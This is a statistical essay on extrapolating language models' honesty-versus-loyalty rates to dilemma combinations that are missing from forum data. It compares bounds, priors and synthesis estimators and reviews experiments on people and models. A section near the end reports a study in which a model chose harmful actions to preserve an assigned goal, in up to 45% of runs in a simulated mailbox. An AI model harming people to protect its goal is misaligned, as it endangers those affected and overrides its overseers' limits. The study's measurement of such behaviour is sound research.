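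With only loyalty and harm as factors, the method sets their interaction to zero and gives the same 60% as the additive model. A third factor helps if the combination is missing at only one of that factor's levels. Suppose harmless loyalty posts exist for colleagues but not for friends. Among colleagues, harm raises the honest rate by 8 points when honesty opposes convenience and by 4 points when it opposes loyalty. Among friends, harm raises it by 12 points when honesty opposes convenience. If the three-way interaction is zero, harm's effect among friends must also be 4 points smaller when honesty opposes loyalty, which makes it 8 points. If the honest rate in friends' harmful loyalty posts is 62%, the missing rate for their harmless loyalty posts is 54%.

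This is a weaker assumption than additivity, since loyalty and harm may still interact. However, the data can't test it, because the seven observed cells are just enough to determine the overall average, three main effects and three two-way interactions.

In forum posts, harmless loyalty is probably rare among both friends and colleagues. If both cells are empty, there are two unknown rates and only one equation, so infinitely many pairs of rates are possible. More generally, the equations that set interactions to zero must be enough to determine every missing rate separately. With both cells empty, some effects can still be estimated:

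| Still estimable | Mixed together |
|---|---|
| Main effect of closeness | Main effect of loyalty |
| Interaction of closeness and loyalty | Main effect of harm |
| Interaction of closeness and harm | Interaction of loyalty and harm |

This is because adding the same number of points to both missing rates changes no observed rate and no effect in the left column, but it changes every effect in the right column and the overall average. Separating them requires also setting the interaction of loyalty and harm to zero, which brings back the additive model.

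The estimand also differs from the average over forum posts because Yu and Ding give every combination of the other factors equal weight. In the invented table, the missing cell would therefore affect half of the loyalty estimate instead of 40.2%.

They simulated 1,000 datasets in which one of eight combinations never occurred, and their 95% intervals contained the true effects 92% to 96% of the time. But the simulations assumed that the factors don't interact, so the test shows only that the weights work when that assumption is true, and doesn't show how likely it is to be true.

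Their application uses a US health survey to study four chemicals and heart rate in 2,003 women. Two of the chemicals, 1,4-dichlorobenzene and MTBE, raised heart rate by about 1.7 and 2.1 beats a minute. All 16 combinations were present, though one had only 15 women, so the study did not need the extension for missing combinations. None of the six two-way interactions was statistically significant, but two were estimated at about −1.6, nearly as large as the effects of the two chemicals. Treating such interactions as zero just because they fell short of significance would be risky.

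### Borrowing from other language models

Most studies of forum dilemmas test several language models, which raises the question of whether one model's data can help fill the gaps in another's. *Synthetic Combinations* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Vijaykumar, 2024) presents a method for estimating how each of many units would respond to every combination of several interventions. If the units are ten language models and the interventions are ten yes-or-no features of a dilemma, there are 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 rates to estimate.

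The method assumes that the units resemble each other, so that each unit's responses are a mixture of a few common patterns. In a table with a row for each model and a column for each combination, this means that the table has low rank. The method also assumes sparsity, so that only a few features and interactions affect each unit. It first uses the Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, to learn which features and interactions matter. It then uses the similarity between units to fill in the rest. On ratings of sets of films, it outperformed methods that used only one of the assumptions.

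Similarity between the models could help if only some of them had answered the harmless loyalty dilemmas, perhaps because one was too expensive to test on every post. But a combination missing from the forum is missing for every model, which leaves its whole column empty. Any mixture of the other columns could fill it without raising the rank, so the models' similarity still leaves infinitely many possible answers.

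Agarwal and colleagues do allow for combinations that no unit has received, but the estimate for such a combination has to come from sparsity. To see what sparsity can do in the invented table, code loyalty and harm as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and write the honest rate as a constant plus three terms, one for each feature and one for their product. The coefficients that fit the three full cells are

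$$c_{\text{loyalty}} = \frac{m-100}{4}, \qquad c_{\text{harm}} = \frac{80-m}{4}, \qquad c_{\text{both}} = \frac{60-m}{4}$$

A missing rate of 60%, 80% or 100% makes one of these coefficients zero. All three solutions are equally sparse, and the posts give no reason to prefer the one without an interaction. A Lasso with a tiny penalty on these three coefficients would give 80%, which minimises the sum of their absolute values. It would then predict that loyalty has no effect when nobody gets hurt, whereas the additive model predicts an effect of −20 points.

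Sparsity is more useful when the missing combinations are scattered, because the observed ones can then show which interactions matter. Here, every combination that includes loyalty without harm is missing. The models' similarity would help only after someone had written new dilemmas, when results from a few models might predict those from the others. The saving would be modest, since asking another model the same question usually costs little.

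### Priors that admit ignorance

A Bayesian analyst can include the interaction in the model and give it a prior. Suppose the prior for the interaction is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the prior for the effect of loyalty in harmless posts is very wide. The posts contain almost no information about the interaction, so the analysis barely changes its distribution. The missing rate is then 60%, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 80%, and the average effect is −20, with an interval of about −28 to −12. The additive model's interval for the missing rate was only 58% to 62%, which is too narrow, and a Bayesian version of that model would give one just as narrow.

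The prior for loyalty's effect matters too. If it has the same centre and spread as the prior for the interaction, the −20 points are split equally between loyalty's effect and the interaction, and the missing rate becomes 70%, much as with a ridge penalty. Even a prior that looks neutral can affect the estimate. If every missing rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the best guess is 50%, which makes the average effect −24.

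A prior is easier than bounds to combine with a few real posts. Suppose readers confirm that all 20 harmless loyalty posts are genuine, and the model picks honesty in 15 of them. That rate of 75% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the posts and the prior get about equal weight. The combined estimate is about 68%, plus or minus 14 points, which puts the average effect between about −22 and −11.

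The analyst could also estimate the spread of the prior from other data. If 30 other values conflict with honesty both with and without harm, and their interactions with harm have a standard deviation of 8 points, then 8 points is a reasonable spread for loyalty's prior. This assumes that loyalty is typical of those values. That is doubtful if loyalty dilemmas without harm are missing because people find them too easy to post about, since the model may find them easy as well.

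### Importing outside evidence

Zivich and colleagues, whose work on HIV trials illustrated extrapolation past a threshold, propose to fill such gaps with a synthesis estimator. It divides the average effect into two parts:

$$\psi = \psi_0\, P(\text{supported}) + \psi_1\, P(\text{unsupported})$$

A statistical model estimates ψ₀ from the data. For ψ₁, the analyst builds a mathematical model from outside information, such as other studies or knowledge of how a drug works. Since nobody is likely to know ψ₁ exactly, the analyst specifies a range or distribution for it and assumes that this includes the true value.

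For the invented table, ψ₀ is −20. Suppose an experiment with specially written dilemmas finds that loyalty lowers the honest rate by 25 points when nobody gets hurt, with an interval of 19 to 31 points. The synthesis estimate is 0.598 × (−20) + 0.402 × (−25) = −22.0, and the uncertainty about ψ₁ alone gives a range of −24.4 to −19.6.

The narrow range is justified only if the experimental result also applies to the forum's dilemmas. The experiment should test the same version of the model with the same instructions, and loyalty must have the same meaning in both sources. If the experiment's dilemmas are about close friends and the forum's harmless posts would mostly be about colleagues, the analyst should widen the range for ψ₁ or adjust the result for how close the relationship is.

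The outside result must also be on a suitable scale. Zivich and colleagues have one estimator that uses outside information about the average outcome on each side of the comparison, and another that uses outside information about how the effect changes with the covariate. They warn about odds ratios in particular. Suppose loyalty divides the odds of honesty by 4 in every dilemma, and the honest rate without loyalty is 90% in half of the dilemmas and 50% in the other half. With loyalty, the rates are 69% and 20%. The average rate falls from 70% to about 45%, which divides its odds by only 2.9, so applying the factor of 4 to the average would overstate the effect of loyalty.

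### Choosing a method

*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys similar problems across the sciences and matches the remedy to the kind of gap. The standard remedies are to reduce the influence of extreme weights when overlap is thin, and to restrict the question or report bounds when there is no support at all. That is a sensible starting point, but an analyst of dilemmas also has to consider what other information is available.

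| Available information | Method | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the full cells | Bounds | A stated limit on the interaction, or nothing |
| Scores for loyalty or harm | Smoothness bounds | A limit on how fast the honest rate changes |
| The combination at one level of a third feature | Yu and Ding's weights | A three-way interaction of zero |
| The combination for some language models | *Synthetic Combinations* | Similarity between the models |
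| A few genuine posts | A prior on the interaction | Interactions of other values |
| A relevant experiment | A synthesis estimator | The assumption that its result carries over |

The bounds without assumptions are always worth computing, because they take a few minutes and may already answer the question. If the question is whether loyalty lowers the honest rate on average in the invented table, the bounds of −44.1 to −3.9 are enough, since both are negative. If readers need the size of the effect, the analyst can add the range of −24.0 to −16.0, along with the reason for the 10-point limit on interactions and the size of interaction that would halve the estimate. It is best to choose the limit before seeing the results, because an analyst who chooses it afterwards can get almost any degree of precision.

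Keeping the original estimand is hardest to justify when readers mainly care about the missing cell. Without further assumptions, the posts are consistent with an effect of anywhere from −80 to +20 points when nobody gets hurt. Limiting the interaction narrows this range, but how much depends on the limit the analyst is willing to assume. Finding out how a model treats harmless secrets requires testing it on dilemmas that include them.

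## Experiments that separate loyalty, honesty and harm

Experimenters who write their own dilemmas can include combinations of loyalty and harm that are missing from a forum. An analyst can also use their results to test extrapolation, by hiding the results for one combination, predicting them from the others, and comparing the prediction with the actual results.

### Reporting a stranger, a friend or a brother

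Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, gave six language models a version of the whistleblower's dilemma, in which someone sees a crime and has to decide whether to report it. They separately varied the severity of the crime, which stands for harm, and the witness's closeness to the offender, which stands for loyalty because people usually owe more loyalty to those they are close to. Severity has four levels. Assaults range from shoving someone in a hallway to a beating that puts the victim in hospital, and frauds range from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000. The offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member.

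Each of the 16 combinations appears in 27 versions, with different crimes and wordings. The models answered three questions about every version: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would. That makes 16 × 27 × 3 = 1,296 prompts.

For all six models and all three questions, reporting became more common as the crime got worse and less common as the offender got closer. Kim and colleagues note that West, Huff and Saldana (2023) found the same for human witnesses. The models answered "yes" about half the time when predicting what people do, but above 90% of the time on average when saying what was right or what they would do themselves. Closeness also made much less difference to their answers about what was right or what they would do. An analyst could therefore conclude from the same dilemmas that loyalty matters a lot or hardly at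 all, depending on which question the models answered.

### Hiding the cell for a minor crime by a relative

In this design, the cell most like a harmless loyalty post is a minor crime by a family member. Kim and colleagues print the 16 rates for each model and question only as heatmap images, without a table of values, so nobody can run the test from the article alone. Their data are public, though, and the test would be simple:

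1. Remove the rate for minor crimes by family members.
2. Fit an additive model to the other 15 rates. If R is the sum of the three remaining rates for minor crimes, C the sum of the three remaining rates for family members, and G the sum of all 15, the prediction is (4R + 4C − G)/9.
3. Make a second prediction with a logistic regression on the number of "yes" answers in each cell, which assumes additivity in log-odds.
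4. Compare both predictions with the rate that was removed.

Each cell has 27 prompts, so one changed answer moves a rate by 3.7 points, and a miss of that size would mean little. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave usable answers to only 82% of the prompts about its own decision, so its cells have even fewer answers.

A harder version, and one closer to the forum problem, would remove minor crimes by acquaintances and friends as well.

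The two predictions could differ widely because so many rates are close to 100%. In an invented example, a model would report 99% of critical crimes by strangers, 97% of critical crimes by relatives and 90% of minor crimes by strangers. Additivity in probability predicts 88% for minor crimes by relatives, while additivity in log-odds predicts 75%. If the first rate were 98% instead of 99%, the log-odds prediction would rise to 86%. The log-odds prediction would therefore depend on a difference too small to measure with 27 prompts per cell.

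The question about what people do would allow a better test, because its rates are nearer the middle. Some other models would also allow a better test. Kim and colleagues also tested four versions of OLMo, a family of open models, and three answered that they would report only 53% to 61% of the crimes.

Even a perfect prediction wouldn't settle the question about harmless secrets. The mildest assault is a shove and the mildest fraud costs someone an extra $20, so the experiment has no harmless case either. A successful test would support extrapolating from moderate harm to slight harm, but not from slight harm to none. Reporting a crime is also not quite the same as being honest, since a witness nobody has asked can keep quiet without lying.

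### The same test on people's answers

*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports average ratings from an experiment on people. Participants wrote short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. They then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, if committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a close relative. The scale ran from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). The researchers ran the experiment with 142 people, then repeated it with small changes on another 151.

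We can run a hidden-cell test on these averages by removing one rating from the loyalty-essay group and predicting it from the others. The additive prediction is the fairness-essay group's rating for the same case, minus the average gap between the two groups in the other cases. For the log-odds version, we can rescale the ratings to a 0–1 range and treat them as probabilities.

| Removed rating (loyalty-essay group) | Additive in ratings | Additive in log-odds | Actual |
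|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, first experiment | 4.06 | 4.03 | 3.56 |
| Relative, second experiment | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.45 |
| $1 theft, first experiment | 3.83 | 3.74 | 3.82 |
| $1 theft, second experiment | 3.36 | 3.25 | 3.65 |

For relatives, both methods predict too much reporting, and changing the scale hardly helps. In the first experiment, the loyalty essay lowered the rating for relatives by 0.88 points, more than twice the 0.38 that the additive model predicts. The predictions for the $1 theft are better. One is almost exact, and the error of 0.29 in the second experiment could be due to chance, since a single cell's average has a standard error of about 0.2.

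The additive model fails for relatives because the effect of the essay grew with closeness. In the first experiment, the gap between the groups was 0.11 for strangers, 0.34 for acquaintances and 0.69 for friends. If we extend that trend in a straight line, the prediction for relatives is 3.48, and the same method gives 3.36 in the second experiment. Both are within 0.1 of the actual rating. (The interaction was statistically significant in the first experiment but not clearly so in the second, where p was 0.21 or 0.054 depending on the test.)

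Extrapolation worked well here once the model included an interaction, which the analyst could see in the neighbouring cells. The invented table of forum posts has no such cells. An analyst would need loyalty posts at several levels of harm to see whether the effect of loyalty grew or shrank as harm declined.

This test differs from the forum problem because the essays changed how much weight people gave to loyalty, while forum posts differ in whether loyalty is at stake. Each participant also rated all four relationships for every offence, which may have encouraged them to make distinctions they wouldn't otherwise have made.

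### Loyalty may matter more when the harm is greater

*Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2019) reports ten studies with 2,847 participants in total. Participants consistently expected to protect people close to them who had done something wrong, especially when the act was a severe theft or sexual harassment. This interaction between closeness and severity is rather surprising, because we might expect serious crimes to override loyalty.

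Experiments in this line of research come closer to testing honesty against loyalty than the experiments about reporting do. In *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others* (Baldwin, Berg and colleagues, 2024), for example, participants named someone they knew and imagined seeing that person commit a crime. In the scenario, a police officer then asked whether they had seen it, so protecting the offender meant lying. The first study randomly assigned 697 people in the United States and Japan to a close or distant offender and a more or less serious crime. Baldwin and colleagues report that earlier research in the United States found the largest difference between close and distant offenders for severe crimes, at about 0.9 standard deviations.

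Perhaps people would cover for almost anyone over a petty offence, so closeness matters little until the offence is serious. If language models behaved the same way, loyalty would lower the honest rate by less than 20 points in the harmless posts of the invented table. The missing rate would then be between 60% and 100%, and the average effect of loyalty would be between −20.0 and −3.9 points. Knowing only the direction of the interaction would therefore rule out more than half of the range consistent with the data.

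It would be risky to assume that loyalty matters more to language models as harm increases, as it does to people. The models tested by Kim and colleagues usually said they would report the crime. If a model reports nearly every critical crime, closeness to the offender can only make a difference when the crime is less serious, so loyalty would matter less as harm increases.

The size of the effect also varies between groups of people. On a scale from 1 to 6, Americans in Baldwin and colleagues' study rated their likelihood of protecting an offender at 4.51 on average when the offender was close to them and 3.45 when distant, a difference of 1.06 points. Japanese participants averaged 3.56 and 3.15, a difference of 0.41. Adding the Japanese difference to the American rating for distant offenders would predict a rating of 3.86 for close ones, well below the actual 4.51.

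### Closeness is itself a bundle

These experiments vary closeness separately from severity, but changing closeness affects several values at once. Baldwin and colleagues asked participants what they considered when deciding. Among Americans, imagining a close offender instead of a distant one raised the perceived loyalty of staying silent by 1.10 points on a seven-point scale. It also raised concern about harm to the offender by 1.20 points and the belief that silence served the participant's own interests by 0.84, and lowered concern about harm to other people by 0.98.

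A participant who lies for a brother may be acting out of loyalty, compassion or self-interest. Random assignment shows that closeness caused the difference in lying, but not which of these motives was responsible. The same is true of a prompt that replaces "a stranger" with "their sibling".

Loyalty can also be a reason to tell the truth. Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to say that reporting the offender was loyal, whoever the offender was. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between loyalties, such as loyalty to a colleague and to the organisation. A language model that reports a friend's fraud may therefore be putting the employer first rather than giving loyalty little weight.

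To separate loyalty from the other motives, an experimenter would have to keep the relationship the same and vary only the obligation, for example by having a friend ask for secrecy in one version of the dilemma but not in the other. This would hold compassion and self-interest roughly constant, but it would not show whether the model treats a promise as a matter of loyalty or of honesty.

### How well additive models predict language models' choices

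In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Brandon Jaipersaud and Elliot Creager directly tested additivity in a language model. In each dilemma, the model can either do something harmful to preserve a goal, such as finishing a project on time or saving a hundred people, or refuse and lose the goal. They crossed 14 goals with 18 harms and gave all 252 resulting conflicts to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

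First, the model compared goals with goals and harms with harms, and a Bradley–Terry model turned these answers into a score for each goal's importance and each harm's severity. Next, the model faced the conflicts themselves, and the researchers recorded the log-odds of choosing the harmful action. They then fitted this equation to some of the conflicts and used it to predict the rest:

$$D_{ij} = \alpha + \beta_G G_i - \beta_H H_j$$

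Here D is the log-odds for goal i and harm j, G is the goal's importance and H is the harm's severity. The equation has no interaction term. The next table shows how much of the variation in the hidden conflicts each model explained.

| Model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Importance of the goal only | 23% |
| Severity of the harm only | 30% |
| Both, without an interaction | 56% |
| Both, with an interaction | 59% |
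| A separate effect for every goal and harm, without interactions | 81% |
| The same, with a simple form of interaction | 89% |

The fifth row is a hidden-cell test much like the one proposed for whistleblowing, and additivity does well in it. Most of the variation that the two scores missed came from particular goals and harms rather than from interactions between them. The last row shows that interactions still mattered somewhat. Even with 81% of the variance explained, the typical error is about 44% of the standard deviation of the log-odds, which is too large to predict a single cell precisely.

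This is good evidence for using log-odds when the hidden cells are scattered and each goal and harm also appears in many other conflicts. The researchers also hid every conflict that involved a particular harm and predicted them from the harm's severity score. This test is more like a forum gap, and the additive model still explained 56% of the variation. But the mildest harms were acts such as sending an internal meeting schedule to an outsider, so this experiment has no harmless cell either. It also covers only one language model, and none of the goals is loyalty to a friend.

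Additive models have had some success with forum dilemmas too. Bhatia and colleagues showed their dilemmas to human participants and predicted the participants' choices from the pros and cons that GPT-3.5-turbo had listed. Standard decision models, which give each attribute a weight and add up the results, predicted choices better than models based on the raw text, demographics or personality. However, the test dilemmas came from the same sources as the rest and had the same bundles, so good predictions are no more reassuring here than in cross-validation.

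### What carries over from short prompts to forum posts

Most of these experiments describe a dilemma in a sentence or two, while a forum post may include years of history, the writer's excuses and several people's feelings. Bhatia and colleagues criticise decision research for relying on simple artificial choices. They point out, for example, that people's choices between gambles in the laboratory are only weakly related to the risks they take in everyday life.

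Jaipersaud and Creager measured what happens to a language model's choices when a dilemma gets more context. They embedded 94 of their conflicts in short fictional scenarios and compared the log-odds of the harmful choice with those from the original prompts:

$$D_{\text{scenario}} = -7.53 + 1.10\, D_{\text{short}}$$

Context made the model much less likely to choose the harmful action. If the log-odds of choosing it were 5 in the short prompt (a probability of 99%), the equation gives log-odds of −2.0 in the scenario (a probability of 12%). An analyst who assumed the rate from the short prompt also applied in the scenario would greatly overestimate how often the model chooses the harmful action there.

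Differences between conflicts carried over better from the short prompts to the scenarios. The slope was close to 1, so two conflicts that differed by one unit of log-odds in the short prompts differed by about one unit in the scenarios, on average. But the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.69, so the order of conflicts often changed.

On the probability scale, even the differences between conflicts changed. In the short vignettes, log-odds of 5 and 7 correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 99.9%, less than one percentage point apart. According to the equation, the same two conflicts would have probabilities of about 12% and 54% in the scenarios. A short vignette can therefore make a feature look unimportant just because nearly all the answers are the same.

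How much a prompt leaves unsaid also affects the model's behavior. In a simulated mailbox, the model took the harmful action in 45% of runs when it was told in the prompt that this was the only way to preserve the goal, and in 25% when it had to infer this from the messages. Kim and colleagues state the crime and the relationship in their prompts, whereas people who post on forums often leave readers to infer the stakes.

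Research on people gives some reason to trust the direction of vignette results. In another experiment by Waytz and colleagues, 157 online workers wrote about fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers and then had a chance to report somebody's poor work. Those who wrote about fairness were more willing to report it, by 0.37 standard deviations. Participants thought the report was real, and the effect was about as large as in the two experiments with imagined crimes (0.47 and 0.36). *When the Ones We Love Misbehave* likewise found that people judged close others more leniently than strangers or acquaintances in hypothetical cases, remembered events and daily reports.

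The size of an effect is harder to generalize. Matthew Warren, editor of the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, points out that participants in *Punish or Protect?* only predicted their own behaviour. Weidman and colleagues suspect people may be even more willing to lie to the police for a loved one than they expect to be.

Yes-or-no answers also hide a lot about how someone weighs competing values. *The Relational Nature of Punishment* reports five experiments with 2,170 people. Participants wanted authorities to be more lenient with offenders they were close to, but were more likely to confront those offenders themselves. A model that advised someone to give a friend a week to confess would be responding to both loyalty and honesty, but a yes-or-no answer about whether it would report the friend would show only one of them.

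For these reasons, using an experiment to justify an assumption about the interaction is safer than copying the experiment's rate into the missing cell. Suppose an experiment on the model under study found that loyalty changes the log-odds of honesty equally with and without harm. That would support the earlier log-odds prediction of 51% for the missing rate in the invented table. Because the experiment used short prompts, the analyst might allow the effect in harmless forum posts to be between 0.5 and 1.5 times the effect in harmful ones. The missing rate would then be between 35% and 67%, and the average effect of loyalty between about −30 and −17 points. A synthesis estimator could use this range directly. It is narrower than the bounds without assumptions, but still too wide to determine whether loyalty matters more or less when nobody gets hurt.
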